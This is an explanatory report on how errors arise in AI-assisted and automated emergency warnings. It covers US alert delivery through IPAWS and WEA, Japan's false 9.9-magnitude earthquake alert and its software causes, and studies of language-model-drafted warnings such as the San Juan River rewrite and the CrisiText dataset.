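# Errors in AI-assisted emergency warnings: how they arise, how they are caught and who answers for them

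## How a public warning is made and where AI enters

A public warning is a message in which a government body tells people about a danger near them and what to do about it. In the United States, thousands of federal, state, tribal, territorial and local bodies, called alerting authorities, are authorized to send one. The National Weather Service, the federal forecasting agency, warns of storms and floods. Counties and cities usually issue evacuation orders through their emergency management offices. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites Argonne National Laboratory's finding that more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff.

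Software has long helped to produce public warnings. Fixed-rule automation follows steps written in advance, such as sending a notice whenever a river gauge passes twelve feet. A machine-learning model learns from examples, so after training on past storms it can estimate how high a river will rise in the next one. Generative AI is a type of machine learning that produces new text or images from a prompt, usually with a large language model such as ChatGPT or Gemini. An AI-assisted warning is one that a machine-learning system, generative or not, has helped to detect, write, translate, summarise or pass on. Many warnings go wrong without AI because a person typed the wrong thing or left out information.

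### From the river to the draft

On a monitored river, a flood warning usually starts with a gauge that reports the water level at short intervals. Software applies a fixed rule to each reading, comparing it with a flood stage that hydrologists set in advance for that stretch of river. Forecasters then estimate how high the water will rise and when, largely with hydrological models, which are equations for runoff and flow. Google and others now also use machine learning to forecast floods, with neural networks trained on past rainfall and river records.

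The next step is deciding whether to warn the public. For floods, a forecaster or county official normally decides, often using thresholds in a written plan. In earthquake early warning, where seconds count, no person makes the decision. Some of the emergency managers Greenberg and Anderson consulted would like AI to compare incoming data with their plans and alert them when a threshold is reached. AI would then directly inform the decision to warn, but most of these managers don't yet have such a system.

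The next step is writing the text. Grist, a US news outlet that covers climate, printed an alert that a New Mexico county sent as the San Juan River rose. It began: "Breeched banks. The water is rising. EVACUATE NOW." The rest was a note that McGee Park was open for people, pets and RVs.

Warning researchers have a checklist for such messages. Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany, set it out for a congressional subcommittee: according to Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, every warning needs

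- the source, meaning who is sending it
- the hazard and its impacts
- the location under threat
- the time of the threat
- guidance on the protective action, meaning what people should do to protect themselves.

The San Juan alert gives a hazard, a time (now) and an instruction. It names no sender, and the only place it mentions is the shelter, so a reader cannot tell who has to leave. Such omissions are common. Sutton and her colleagues reviewed the first decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts (2012 to 2022), the short warnings sent to mobile phones, and found that only 8.5% of the messages included all five kinds of content. ChatGPT appeared at the very end of that period, so the figure is a baseline for what officials and their templates produced before generative AI was widely available.

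A warning that contains all five can also fail if people don't understand its terms. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, reproduce an alert from a simulated county that tells people in "sectors 7A & 7B" to "initiate SIP protocols", where SIP stands for shelter in place. Real alerts also use terms that confuse people. In a study that Sutton cites, a significant portion of respondents could not work out what "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" required of them.

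Generative AI fits most naturally into drafting. Grist gave the San Juan text to Sutton, who ran it through a language model that the startup EM1 had trained using her research. The new version opens with the county's name, adds an instruction to move to higher ground, and warns against walking or driving through floodwater. Sutton thought it far better, and it is. But it also has three bracketed blanks for facts the model could not supply because only the county had them: where the river is rising, which area must evacuate and the official source of updates.

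Some of the improvement also comes from length. The original is about 90 characters long, the limit of the older phone-alert format, so its writer was probably short of space. The rewrite is about 240 characters long before its blanks are filled in. A person given that much space might also have named the county.

### Translation and sign-off

Many people in the path of a flood do not read English well. The National Weather Service translates some of its products with a machine-learning system. A county without such a system may use a template translated in advance, which is fixed-rule automation, or have a staff member translate with a chatbot. Participants told Greenberg and Anderson that they already use language models for translation, among other tasks.

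Since 2024, South Korea's government has followed a fixed rule for adding English to the disaster texts that sound an alarm. It gives only the type of hazard, from an official list, and an earthquake's magnitude in English. Yu Jae-seon (2026), reporting for the news agency Newspim, found that the danger area, the shelter and the protective action stay in Korean. Heat is not on the list. A Swedish tourist who put a heat warning through a translation app understood roughly that she should be careful of the heat. An Italian student uses a translator or an AI tool for each alert, except on the subway, where she often doesn't bother. The government offers an app with disaster texts in five foreign languages, but visitors must know about it and install it. Otherwise, any translation happens on the recipient's phone after the alert is released, with software that the alerting authority neither chose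 nor tested.

In a careful agency, a named person signs off on the finished text before release. This step needs no automation, and no federal rule guarantees it. Sutton told Congress that an agency can join the national system without any internal policy or procedure for using it. One person must complete a two-hour online course, and one must show that they can send a message in a training environment. The monthly proficiency test checks the software, and a message reading "Test, Test, Test" passes.

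### Release and delivery

The county official now presses send in software from a private vendor. The software puts the alert into the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), which FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions About IPAWS* describes as a digital format for exchanging emergency alerts over several pathways at once. A CAP message has labelled fields for the event, its urgency and severity, the area, the expiry time and the instructions, so broadcasting equipment and phone networks can read it without a person retyping anything.

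The form goes to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs as a gateway between alerting authorities and the networks that reach the public. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) traces the system to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when state and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no alerts over the broadcast system before landfall. Each pathway then had its own procedure. IPAWS sends one message to phones, broadcasters, the government's weather radio network and internet services at the same time.

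Before passing an alert on, IPAWS authenticates the sender and validates that the message conforms to CAP. Both checks follow fixed rules, and neither tests whether the content is accurate. A correctly formatted alert from a real county would pass even if it named the wrong valley or a chatbot wrote it.

Warnings reach phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA). Most carriers use cell broadcast, in which towers transmit the message to every compatible phone in range, without a list of numbers or any sign-up. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), an order and set of proposals from the federal communications regulator, gives the system's limits. A message can have up to 360 characters, and carriers must also transmit a version of at most 90 characters for older networks, though the FCC now proposes to retire this shorter version. Carriers must cover the whole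 target area and spill over its edge by no more than a tenth of a mile. That precision isn't required for older networks and devices or for phones with location services off, which is one reason people get alerts meant for somewhere else.

Carriers also differ in how often they repeat a message. In letters to the FCC in 2021, AT&T said it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon said it repeated them once, a minute after the first transmission. With those settings, a driver who entered the flooded valley ten minutes after the first transmission could have received the alert on AT&T but not on Verizon.

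Radio, television, cable and satellite services use the Emergency Alert System (EAS). Stations collect CAP messages from IPAWS over the internet and also monitor one another's broadcasts. Each alert carries audio codes for the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time, and a station's equipment repeats the alert if the area code matches one the station has programmed. The smallest area a code can specify is part of a county, so an alert about a flood along one river can interrupt programmes for many people who live nowhere near it.

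All of these delivery systems run on fixed rules, and much of the participation is voluntary. US broadcasters must carry a message from the President, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they can choose whether to carry state and local alerts, which most do, and that phone companies can choose whether to take part in WEA. In Japan, by contrast, the Meteorological Service Act requires the Japan Meteorological Agency to notify NHK, the public broadcaster, of its warnings, including flood warnings, and requires NHK to broadcast them immediately.

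Weather apps, news sites, search engines and chatbots, which are outside official control, then pick up the alert and repeat it. An app that copies the CAP text to a screen follows a fixed rule. A search engine uses machine learning to choose which page comes first. Chatbots and AI-written search summaries use generative AI to write new sentences about the flood, which no county official approves. Learning systems are therefore used early in the chain, for forecasting and writing, and late in it, for translating and retelling. The authentication and format checks in between are done almost entirely by conventional software.

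### Four ways a warning fails

A flood warning can fail its audience in four ways, whatever kind of software or person is behind the failure.

| Failure | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A warning of a danger that does not exist or does not threaten those who receive it | Phones sound in a hill town that the river cannot reach |
| Missed warning | A real danger for which people receive no warning, or receive it too late to act | The alert arrives after water has covered the only road out |
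| Content error | A wrong or missing fact in a warning of a real danger, such as the place, time, severity or protective action | The alert directs people to a shelter on the wrong bank |
| False reassurance | Telling people that there is no warning or danger while an official warning is in force | A resident asks a chatbot and reads that no flood warning exists, an hour after the county issued one |

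The first three kinds of error are much older than AI. The San Juan alert had a content error by this definition because it omitted the place, and nothing in Grist's account suggests that software wrote it. A fixed-rule system can turn a correct warning into a false alarm when a carrier's signal spills into the next town. False reassurance differs from the other three because it usually requires a second source. A county seldom contradicts its own alert, but a service that answers questions about the alert can, and there are now more such services.

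At least one content error from generative AI has been reported in the United States. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told Grist that after Hurricane Isaias a meteorologist called her about a graphic from a county emergency manager. It showed where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. The manager had made it with a chatbot to get local officials to focus on the risk, but it was meteorologically wrong. The story is second-hand, and Myers did not say that anyone was harmed.

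### How far US emergency managers use generative AI

Nobody seems to have measured how often staff use AI to write public warnings. It can't be worked out from the released alerts, because the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) has no standard field for how the text was written. Staff who use a chatbot against their employer's rules also have little reason to disclose it.

The available evidence of AI use is testimony. According to Grist, most emergency management agencies do not permit employees to use generative AI, yet Myers and most other experts think its use is already pervasive in state and local offices. Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management at Pierce College, called official adoption "pretty low" but said people are "absolutely" using it unofficially, through personal or free accounts. Sutton has come closest to seeing this use firsthand. Managers who attend her training often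 show her good alerts they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini, but those are classroom exercises. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, has drafted practice alerts with AI but has never had to send one. EM1 has contracts with about a hundred agencies and school districts, none of which yet uses it to automate extreme weather alerts.

Greenberg and Anderson drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Language models were the most common example of AI already in use, for tasks including research, note-taking, translation and planning. Some participants had an approved tool, while others used personal accounts and entered only public information because they did not fully understand how the services store data. Participants mainly mentioned drafting warnings as a possible use of AI, although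 one official's city was building dispatch software that would automate notifications after a human approves them. The Markle Foundation launched the project behind the workshops, and its summary report, *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), describes adoption as happening "unevenly and informally". Neither report gives a percentage of users, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI may not be typical of the field.

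Two surveys have relevant figures, but neither fully answers the question. Deloitte (2025), working with the National Emergency Management Association, contacted 55 state and territorial agencies in late 2024 and early 2025, and 42 responded. Of the 39 that answered a question about technologies they could benefit from but were not actively using, 79% picked AI or machine learning. This is consistent with the claim that official adoption is low. But the question grouped all kinds of AI together, the answers are well over a year old, and an agency's reply would not capture its staff's use of AI on their own accounts.

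The other survey, by MissionSquare Research Institute, went to 2,000 individual state and local government employees of all kinds, and 46% said they use AI tools at work. Daily users made up 17%, if that figure is a share of the whole sample. If emergency managers resemble other government employees in this respect, the experts' impression of widespread quiet use is believable. But the survey does not show how often a chatbot's draft has gone out as an actual warning.

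## Earthquake alerts issued without human approval

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and alert people before the strong shaking reaches them. A flood forecaster usually has minutes or hours to decide whether to issue a warning, but in an earthquake there are only seconds, so software makes the decision and sends the alert by itself.

### How the software computes a warning

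An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave at the same moment. P waves travel at about 7 kilometres a second and usually cause only a light tremor. S waves travel at about 4 kilometres a second and bring the strong shaking. Instruments near the source record the P waves first and pass the data to a computer almost instantly, so an alert can reach more distant towns before the S waves do.

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) runs one of the world's best-documented systems. Its main method has five steps:

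1. Seismometers on land and on the seabed detect the first P waves.
2. Software estimates where the earthquake started from the times at which the waves reached different stations.
3. It estimates the magnitude, which is the size of the earthquake at its source, from the size of the recorded waves and the distance they have travelled.
4. From the location and magnitude it predicts the intensity, which is the strength of shaking at a given place. Japan's intensity scale runs from 0 to 7, with levels 5 and 6 each split into lower and upper.
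5. If the prediction crosses a fixed threshold, the software issues the alert, then updates its estimates as more stations report.

JMA uses two thresholds because it issues two kinds of alert. According to Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese news site, one station is enough for a "forecast", which covers predicted shaking from about intensity 3. Forecasts go to users such as factories that stop machines automatically, and JMA doesn't send them directly to the public. A public "warning" requires at least two stations and a prediction of either intensity 5-lower or more, or a high level of the slow swaying that affects tall buildings.

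Since 2018 JMA has also used a second method, called PLUM, which does not estimate the earthquake's source. When a station records strong shaking, the software predicts similar shaking in the area around it. This avoids errors about the source, but PLUM can't predict anything until strong shaking reaches a station. JMA's log of a magnitude 6.9 earthquake off north-eastern Japan in November 2025 includes an alert based on PLUM alone. The first message gave a placeholder magnitude of 1.0, because PLUM doesn't calculate one. It went out 1.1 seconds after detection, but 67 seconds had already passed between the start of the earthquake and that detection.

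JMA's published records for April, June and July 2026 list 12 public warnings, issued between 3.8 and 19.8 seconds after the first detection, with a median of about seven seconds. The shaking reached at least 5-lower somewhere in 11 of the 12 cases and 4 in the other. In June and July, two more earthquakes reached 5-lower without a public warning because the software had predicted 4. These results are good, but they reflect only the strongest shaking in each earthquake and don't show how many people received a warning they didn't need.

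### Why nobody can approve it in time

If a shallow earthquake starts 14 kilometres from a seismometer, its P waves reach the instrument after two seconds. If JMA then takes 3.8 seconds to issue the alert, its fastest time in those three months, the alert goes out 5.8 seconds after the earthquake began. The S waves have by then travelled about 23 kilometres, and everyone within that distance of the source feels the strong shaking before the alert. A town 60 kilometres away gets about nine seconds' notice.

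Now suppose that a duty officer has to approve the alert first.

| Time taken to approve | Alert goes out after | Distance within which it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 seconds | 23 km |
| 5 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 43 km |
| 20 seconds | 25.8 seconds | 103 km |
| 60 seconds | 65.8 seconds | 263 km |

Each second of human review adds four kilometres to the radius. Twenty seconds would be fast for someone who has to look at a map, doubt it and decide, and it would already leave the town at 60 kilometres with no warning at all. The places nearest the source, which usually shake hardest, are the first to lose out. (The sums ignore the depth of the earthquake and the time an alert takes to reach a phone.)

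### How sure the software should be

Since no one can check an alert before it goes out, the system's designers must decide in advance how much evidence is enough. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability that dangerous shaking is coming. Let C_F be the loss from a false alarm, such as stopped trains and people hurt while running for cover. Let C_M be the loss from a missed warning, counting only harm that a warning would have prevented. Damage that would have happened anyway, such as a collapsed bridge, doesn't count.

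If the system warns, it causes a needless cost only when there is no danger, which has probability 1 − p. If it does not warn, people bear the avoidable loss with probability p. So

expected cost of warning = (1 − p) × C_F

expected cost of not warning = p × C_M

Warning is the better choice when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

**warn when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)**

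If a missed warning does nineteen times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for sending an alert is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. Out of twenty alerts sent at that probability, nineteen would be false, and together they would do as much harm as the one correct alert prevents. A system whose alerts are mostly false can therefore still be worth having if false alarms do little enough harm compared with missed warnings.

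The rule also explains why Japan has two kinds of alert. A factory that pauses a machine for half a minute loses little, so it can reasonably act on data from a single station. Stopping a large part of a country is much more disruptive. In the same three months of 2026, JMA issued 290 forecasts and 12 public warnings.

C_M and C_F are both harder to estimate than they appear in the formula. C_M depends on the time left before the S waves arrive. Once they have arrived, a warning saves nothing, so no probability justifies sending it. C_F may grow if false alarms make people ignore later warnings, which the section on correction and trust discusses. JMA's public rule uses a predicted intensity, which NHK (2020) describes as accurate to within about one level, and doesn't calculate p. Lowering the threshold to intensity 4 would have produced warnings for the two earthquakes missed in June and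 July, but also more warnings of shaking that did little harm.

And the rule works only if the estimate of danger is roughly right. On 16 October 2026 it was wildly wrong.

### Japan's magnitude 9.9 alert

At about 12:38 that day a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, 160 kilometres below the surface. At 12:40 JMA's software issued a public warning of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands, the chain between Kamchatka and Japan. The warning predicted intensity 7, the top of the scale, for parts of Hokkaido and north-eastern Japan, and extended to central Japan. The strongest shaking recorded in Japan was intensity 1, in the city of Hakodate.

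The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. *Japan's weather agency cancels mistakenly issued 9.9-magnitude quake alert, transit disrupted*, a Kyodo report in The Straits Times (2026), put the energy of a 9.9 at about 22 times that of the 2011 earthquake off north-eastern Japan, which caused a devastating tsunami.

JMA withdrew the warning at 12:48, about eight minutes after issuing it. Hinako Umebayashi (2026) reported for the technology site ITmedia that the agency had cancelled forecasts before but never a public warning. Umebayashi had reported earlier that day that the cancellation set off the same alarm sound on phones as the warning. This frightened some people again, and some users complained that they had heard the alarm twice.

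In Sapporo, 14 trams stopped for several minutes, and some railway lines in Hokkaido suspended services. Bullet trains also stopped on part of the line west of Tokyo. Lianhe Zaobao (2026), a Singapore newspaper, linked the bullet train stoppage to the alert, but the operator, JR Central, said that night that the warning was not the direct cause, according to The Straits Times. The trams are therefore a more reliable example of disruption caused by the alert.

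The mobile carrier NTT Docomo should have sent the warning to all its customers in the area, but Jiji Press (2026), a Japanese news agency, reported that a system fault prevented it. The fault spared people a false alarm this time, but in a real earthquake a very large number of people would have missed the warning.

#### What went wrong

In its first statement (2026), issued the same day, JMA said only that the software had overestimated the magnitude and that the cause was under investigation. Later that day, the agency explained that the software had used two different locations for one earthquake.

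The program first placed the source well east of Kamchatka, then calculated a magnitude of 9.9 using a formula meant for earthquakes near Japan. Such formulas correct for distance because waves weaken as they travel, so the same recorded motion implies a larger earthquake if the source is farther away. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the calculation used data from stations some 1,800 kilometres from the estimated source.

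Next, the program moved the estimated source to the northern Kurils, much closer to Japan, but kept the enormous magnitude it had calculated for the more distant location. As a result, it predicted shaking in Japan.

JMA, which published its findings on 17 November, had already written safeguards against both mistakes. Jiji Press's *Programming Errors behind False Oct. Quake Warning in Japan* (2026) traces the first safeguard to July 2020, when the system issued a false warning after an earthquake near the remote island of Torishima. JMA then set the software to exclude stations more than 700 kilometres from the estimated source when calculating magnitude. That setting was lost when the agency updated its system in 2022 and was not restored until after the October alert.

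The second safeguard dates from 2023 and was supposed to make the program use the same source location for the magnitude and for the predicted shaking, but the programmers had not fully built it into the code, according to Jiji Press's Japanese report of the findings. Either safeguard would probably have prevented this warning if it had worked properly. JMA has since corrected both faults and says it has improved how it manages its programming, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s false 9.9-magnitude quake alert in October caused by programming issues* (2026).

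Four months earlier, on 8 June 2026, the software had mistaken waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines for a magnitude 5.4 earthquake in northern Japan. The resulting alert was only a forecast, with a predicted maximum intensity of 4, so most people never heard about it. In its notice about the alert (2026), JMA promised to work on recognising distant earthquakes. The 700-kilometre rule would probably not have helped in June, because the program had placed the source close to the stations.

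A different threshold would not have helped in October either, because the predicted intensity was far above any sensible cut-off. The software ran as written, but people had made coding mistakes that left two of its rules missing or incomplete.

### A false alert in Nevada and a weak one in Turkey

The United States had its own false alert on 4 December 2025. Shortly after 8 a.m., ShakeAlert, the early warning system that the US Geological Survey runs for the West Coast, reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The Survey removed the event, said that ShakeAlert had released the alert incorrectly, and said it was working to understand why.

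Unlike the Japanese alert, the Nevada alert did not begin with a real earthquake. It also had a smaller reach, since a magnitude 5.9 earthquake threatens a much smaller area than a 9.9.

In Turkey the error was the opposite. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system uses phones as seismometers. When a phone that is lying still senses a sudden movement, it sends a signal and a rough location to Google's servers, which check for the pattern of an earthquake across many phones. The system has two levels of alert. "Be Aware" is an ordinary notification for light shaking. "Take Action" is for stronger shaking, and it fills the screen and makes a loud sound even if the phone is on silent.

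On 6 February 2023 a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 4:17 in the morning, when most people were asleep. Google's system detected it but estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. About ten million people were close enough to have received a Take Action alert, the stronger kind, with up to 35 seconds' notice, but the system sent only 469 of them. Google told the BBC that about half a million people received the weaker kind, which makes no loud sound and so was of little use to anyone asleep.

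*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Google researchers and the Berkeley seismologist Richard Allen, traced the underestimate to limitations in the detection algorithms. After the researchers changed the algorithms and reran the 2023 data, the system produced ten million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This is useful evidence that they had found the fault, but weaker evidence about how the system will handle the next large earthquake, because they already knew the right answer when they made the changes.

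The same paper reports three false alerts among 1,279 events, two of them caused by thunderstorms. That is an impressive record, but a low false-alarm rate gives no information about C_M. The rate would be just as low if the system underestimated every very large earthquake. There are few such earthquakes, but they kill the most people.

### Which of these systems use machine learning

JMA's explanations of the October alert describe formulas, distance limits and program settings, but no trained model. Both of its methods are automated and follow fixed rules. ShakeAlert's two main seismic algorithms are also conventional. One estimates an earthquake's source from the first few seconds of P waves, and the other compares the pattern of strong shaking with stored templates.

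Google's system is harder to classify. It depends on statistics from a huge number of phones, and a company like Google might well use trained models somewhere in the process. But in its analysis, Google blames the detection algorithms for the underestimate and does not say that a machine-learning model caused it. On the evidence so far, none of the three failures can be attributed to AI.

MyShake, a phone app from the University of California, Berkeley, was designed with a small neural network that distinguishes earthquakes from everyday movements such as walking. Many Californians received the Nevada alert through MyShake, but the app's public alerts come from ShakeAlert, not from the neural network.

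Failures in fixed rules can be easier to trace than failures in a neural network. The day after the October alert, a JMA official said that the 700-kilometre limit had not worked, and within a month the agency had found when the setting was lost. If a neural network misjudged a distant earthquake, there might be no single missing setting to find. But JMA had not noticed the missing setting for four years, so ease of inspection is of limited use unless someone checks the rules.

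### What oversight remains

Because people can't approve each earthquake alert, they can instead review and approve the software that sends it and build in automatic checks. Every kind of check has sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

**Plausibility checks** reject results that make no physical sense. On 1 August 2016, a power fault at one station near Tokyo produced a huge false signal, and the software predicted intensity 7 over a wide area. The forecast used only one station, so it did not meet the two-station condition for a public warning. JMA (2016) responded by discarding wave sizes that no earthquake could produce and capping the magnitude.

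Neither measure stopped the October alert. The stations were recording real waves, so the system had no impossible readings to discard. Tiền Phong (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper, quotes JMA as saying that 9.9 is the highest magnitude its system can issue. If that is the limit promised in 2016, it is too high to be much use. Even with a limit of 9.0, the magnitude of Japan's largest recorded earthquake, part of the country would probably still have received a false warning.

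A safeguard can also cause an error. In August 2025, JMA's forecasts briefly put a magnitude 4.6 earthquake off the Pacific coast at 6.4. JMA's review (2025) found that some seabed instruments had gone outside their set range and that the software, as designed, had held their last reading steady for a few seconds. But the software also calculated magnitude from ground displacement, which it obtained by integrating acceleration twice. A constant acceleration a held for t seconds gives a calculated displacement of ½at², so even one centimetre per second squared held for four seconds produces eight centimetres of false displacement. JMA adjusted the permitted range and put the instruments back into use a week later.

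**Agreement between stations or methods** catches broken instruments better than wrong assumptions. Lightning rarely strikes two stations at once, but both can feed correct data into the same faulty calculation. In June 2024 JMA estimated the magnitude of a 6.0 earthquake on the Noto Peninsula at 7.4 and warned 26 prefectures, although only two had shaking of intensity 4 or more. NHK (2024) reported that the nearby instruments were all to the west of the source and that two earthquakes had struck almost together. The estimated location was wrong by 20 kilometres, and a calculation meant for P waves included S waves. The warning was right for people near the source, who felt intensity 5-upper, but was a false alarm for Tokyo.

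Comparing the source-based method with PLUM would be a more independent check, because PLUM doesn't need a location or a magnitude. In October no station in Japan recorded strong shaking, so PLUM should not have triggered a warning. But JMA doesn't require the two methods to agree, and in November 2025 it issued an alert based on PLUM alone. Requiring agreement would have blocked the 9.9 alert. It would also have delayed genuine warnings until strong shaking had reached a station, losing much of the head start that P waves provide. For a prediction as extreme as intensity 7 across a region, a better compromise may be to check whether the stations nearest the supposed source are moving as much as they should.

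**Replay** means running recordings of past earthquakes through the software and comparing the results with what happened. Google did this after the earthquakes in Turkey. Replay is most valuable before an update goes live, when a person still has time to read the results and refuse to release the new version. Replaying the Torishima earthquake through JMA's 2022 system would have directly tested whether the 700-kilometre rule was still in place. NOWnews (2026), a Taiwanese news site, attributes a false Japanese warning in August 2009 to a faulty software modification made the previous day. Replay after every change seems the closest available substitute for human approval, although it can't cover an earthquake unlike any on record.

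**Automatic cancellation** lets JMA's software withdraw a forecast it has already issued when other stations fail to detect the expected waves. A JMA list of cancelled forecasts includes three from 2010, caused by lightning or broken equipment, which the system withdrew 10 to 30 seconds after the first message. In October, many stations had detected waves from a real earthquake, so that test would not have identified the alert as false. JMA doesn't normally cancel a warning merely because later estimates are lower, and it had left earlier overestimates in place. This time the agency judged the prediction to be plainly excessive and withdrew it. The alert had gone out eight minutes earlier to the trams in Sapporo and all other recipients.

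## Warnings drafted by language models

Officials usually have at least a few minutes to write a warning about a flood, fire or storm. A language model can draft one in seconds, but it has only the facts that someone gives it and the patterns it learned in training. Many drafting errors occur when those facts are incomplete and the model fills in the gaps.

### What goes into the request

An official either types a request, called a prompt, into a chatbot or fills in a form that a vendor's software turns into a prompt. The prompt normally contains notes on the incident, the place, some style rules and a length limit. *CrisiText* (Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues, 2025), a large study of AI-written warnings, used a very short prompt, a request for a warning of at most 300 characters about the latest in a list of events, with a suggestion for the reader. In some runs, the prompt also included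 FEMA's safety advice for that kind of emergency or the earlier warnings about the same event.

Officials can take the style rules and advice from published research. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2024) lists 48 hazards with their impacts and 112 statements of protective action. Sutton's 2025 slides for the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) turn the lexicon into questions that a writer answers in order, such as where the threat is, when it begins and what people should do. According to *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*, staff at the consultancy Guidehouse gave a public language model the lexicon's practices, federal message guidelines and FEMA's National Risk Index, then refined the prompts through repeated feedback. The index rates each county's long-term exposure to various hazards, so it can't help a model identify which roads are currently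 flooded.

To write the draft, the model splits all the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the choice. If z_i is the score of token i, then

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j

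If one word is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 2⁵, or 32, times as likely at 0.2. A low temperature therefore makes the wording more predictable, but not more accurate. If the model gives the wrong town's name the highest probability, lowering the temperature makes it choose that name more often.

No step in this procedure involves looking up a fact. Some products search a database first and paste the results into the prompt, but the model still writes from them in the same way.

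### The San Juan River alert, before and after

KSUT's *After torrential flooding, San Juan County, New Mexico, faces new hazards* (2026) reports that the San Juan River gauge in Farmington rose from about 3.5 feet early one Thursday in October 2026 to 14 feet by Friday. Rescuers pulled 200 to 300 people from vehicles, rooftops and other places. Sutton later ran one of San Juan County's short phone alerts from the flood through EM1's model.

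Sutton's checklist gives a way to score the two versions.

| Content | The county's alert | The EM1 rewrite | What a person still had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Missing | "San Juan County" | Nothing |
| Hazard and impacts | "Breeched banks. The water is rising." | "Floodwater is rising" | What the water is doing, such as cutting off roads |
| Location | Missing, apart from the shelter | Two blanks | Where the water is rising and who must leave |
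| Time | Now | Now | Nothing |
| Guidance | Evacuate; McGee Park is open | Leave for higher ground; stay out of floodwater; McGee Park is open | A check that people can reach the park safely |

If a bare mention is enough, the rewrite covers four of the five contents, up from three. It covers the fifth only when someone fills in the location. A third blank, for the official source of updates, is not one of the five.

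The rewrite also leaves out the county's statement that McGee Park takes RVs, and mentions only people and pets. The omission matters to anyone who lives in an RV by the river, and an official would probably miss it without comparing the two texts line by line.

The missing place names were the hardest part to get right. On the Friday, KJZZ's *Rescues and evacuations grip Four Corners region* (2026) reported that officials in Farmington had ordered 600 people to leave, and that the county had also issued evacuations for Rancho de Animas, Pryor Lane and Railroad. Someone in the county had to know those names, type them in and change them as the water spread. A model could not have guessed them from the name of the river. The flood also had an unusual source. Navajo Dam held back most of the river's headwaters, and KSUT traced the surges to two normally dry canyons downstream of the dam.

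With those three names in the evacuation blank, the rewrite would be about 260 characters, which fits the 360-character format. The county would still need a 90-character version for older networks, which would have to omit most of the added safety advice.

Leaving blanks was the right behaviour for the model, because a visible gap is much easier to catch than a plausible guess. A hurried official could still send the message with "[evacuation area]" in it. Sending software could refuse any text that contains a square bracket, a fixed rule that needs no AI.

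The example is only a demonstration, because Sutton picked the better of two alerts and the second came from a model trained on her own work. EM1's executives told Grist that the model is already better than almost any human emergency manager. Grist also reports that it matches or exceeds people on most benchmark tests, but doesn't name the tests or give scores, so both statements remain company claims. Carahsoft's *Learn How AI Can Support Your Agency's Work*, a reseller's sales page, describes an assistant that draws on each agency's own institutional material. If that material includes current evacuation zones and shelter lists, the assistant could fill in some of the blanks, which would help more than better prose, but it would fill them in wrongly if a list were out of date.

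### How CrisiText was built and what it tested

The most detailed evidence on drafting comes from Gonella and colleagues at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the University of Trento in Italy. To build a large collection of warnings for training models, they started with an archive of alerts that more than 1,450 US organisations have sent since 2012 and with the Global Terrorism Database, which describes violent attacks.

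1. They selected 17,771 scenarios that threatened many people at once. The archived earthquake alerts were mostly tests, so a language model invented 100 earthquakes instead.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each description into a list of events in order, about six per scenario.
3. The same model wrote a warning for each event. The prompt asked for a clear place and threat, calm language, and advice taken from FEMA's public safety pages.
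4. It then wrote three flawed versions of each warning. One had an alarmist tone but sound advice, one had a calm tone but subtly bad advice, and one had both faults.

This produced 104,454 good warnings and more than 300,000 flawed ones. They cover 13 types of emergency: attacks, avalanches, earthquakes, floods, heat, hurricanes, landslides, thunderstorms, tornadoes, tsunamis, volcanoes, wildfires and winter weather. Coverage is uneven, with 4,412 attacks but only 231 wildfires and 70 volcanic events.

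Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the good warnings. They found wrong advice in five and made small edits to 38. At that rate, roughly 500 of the supposedly good warnings in the full set contain wrong advice. The six good warnings that the researchers print beside their models' drafts have a more basic problem. None of them names a sender, and three omit the place. The prompt did not require a sender, although the expert guidance behind it lists one as fundamental. Six hand-picked texts are weak evidence about the full set of 104,454, but a model trained on warnings like these will learn to leave out the same things.

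The researchers then compared ways of getting Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to write warnings. They scored each draft with ROUGE-1, which measures how many individual words the draft shares with the good warning for the same event. A score of 1 means all the words match.

| Method | How it works | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The model gets only the request | 0.248 |
| Few-shot | The request also includes two worked examples, style rules and FEMA's advice | 0.305 |
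| ORPO | The model trains on pairs of good and flawed warnings | 0.394 |
| Fine-tuning | The model trains on good warnings only | 0.435 |
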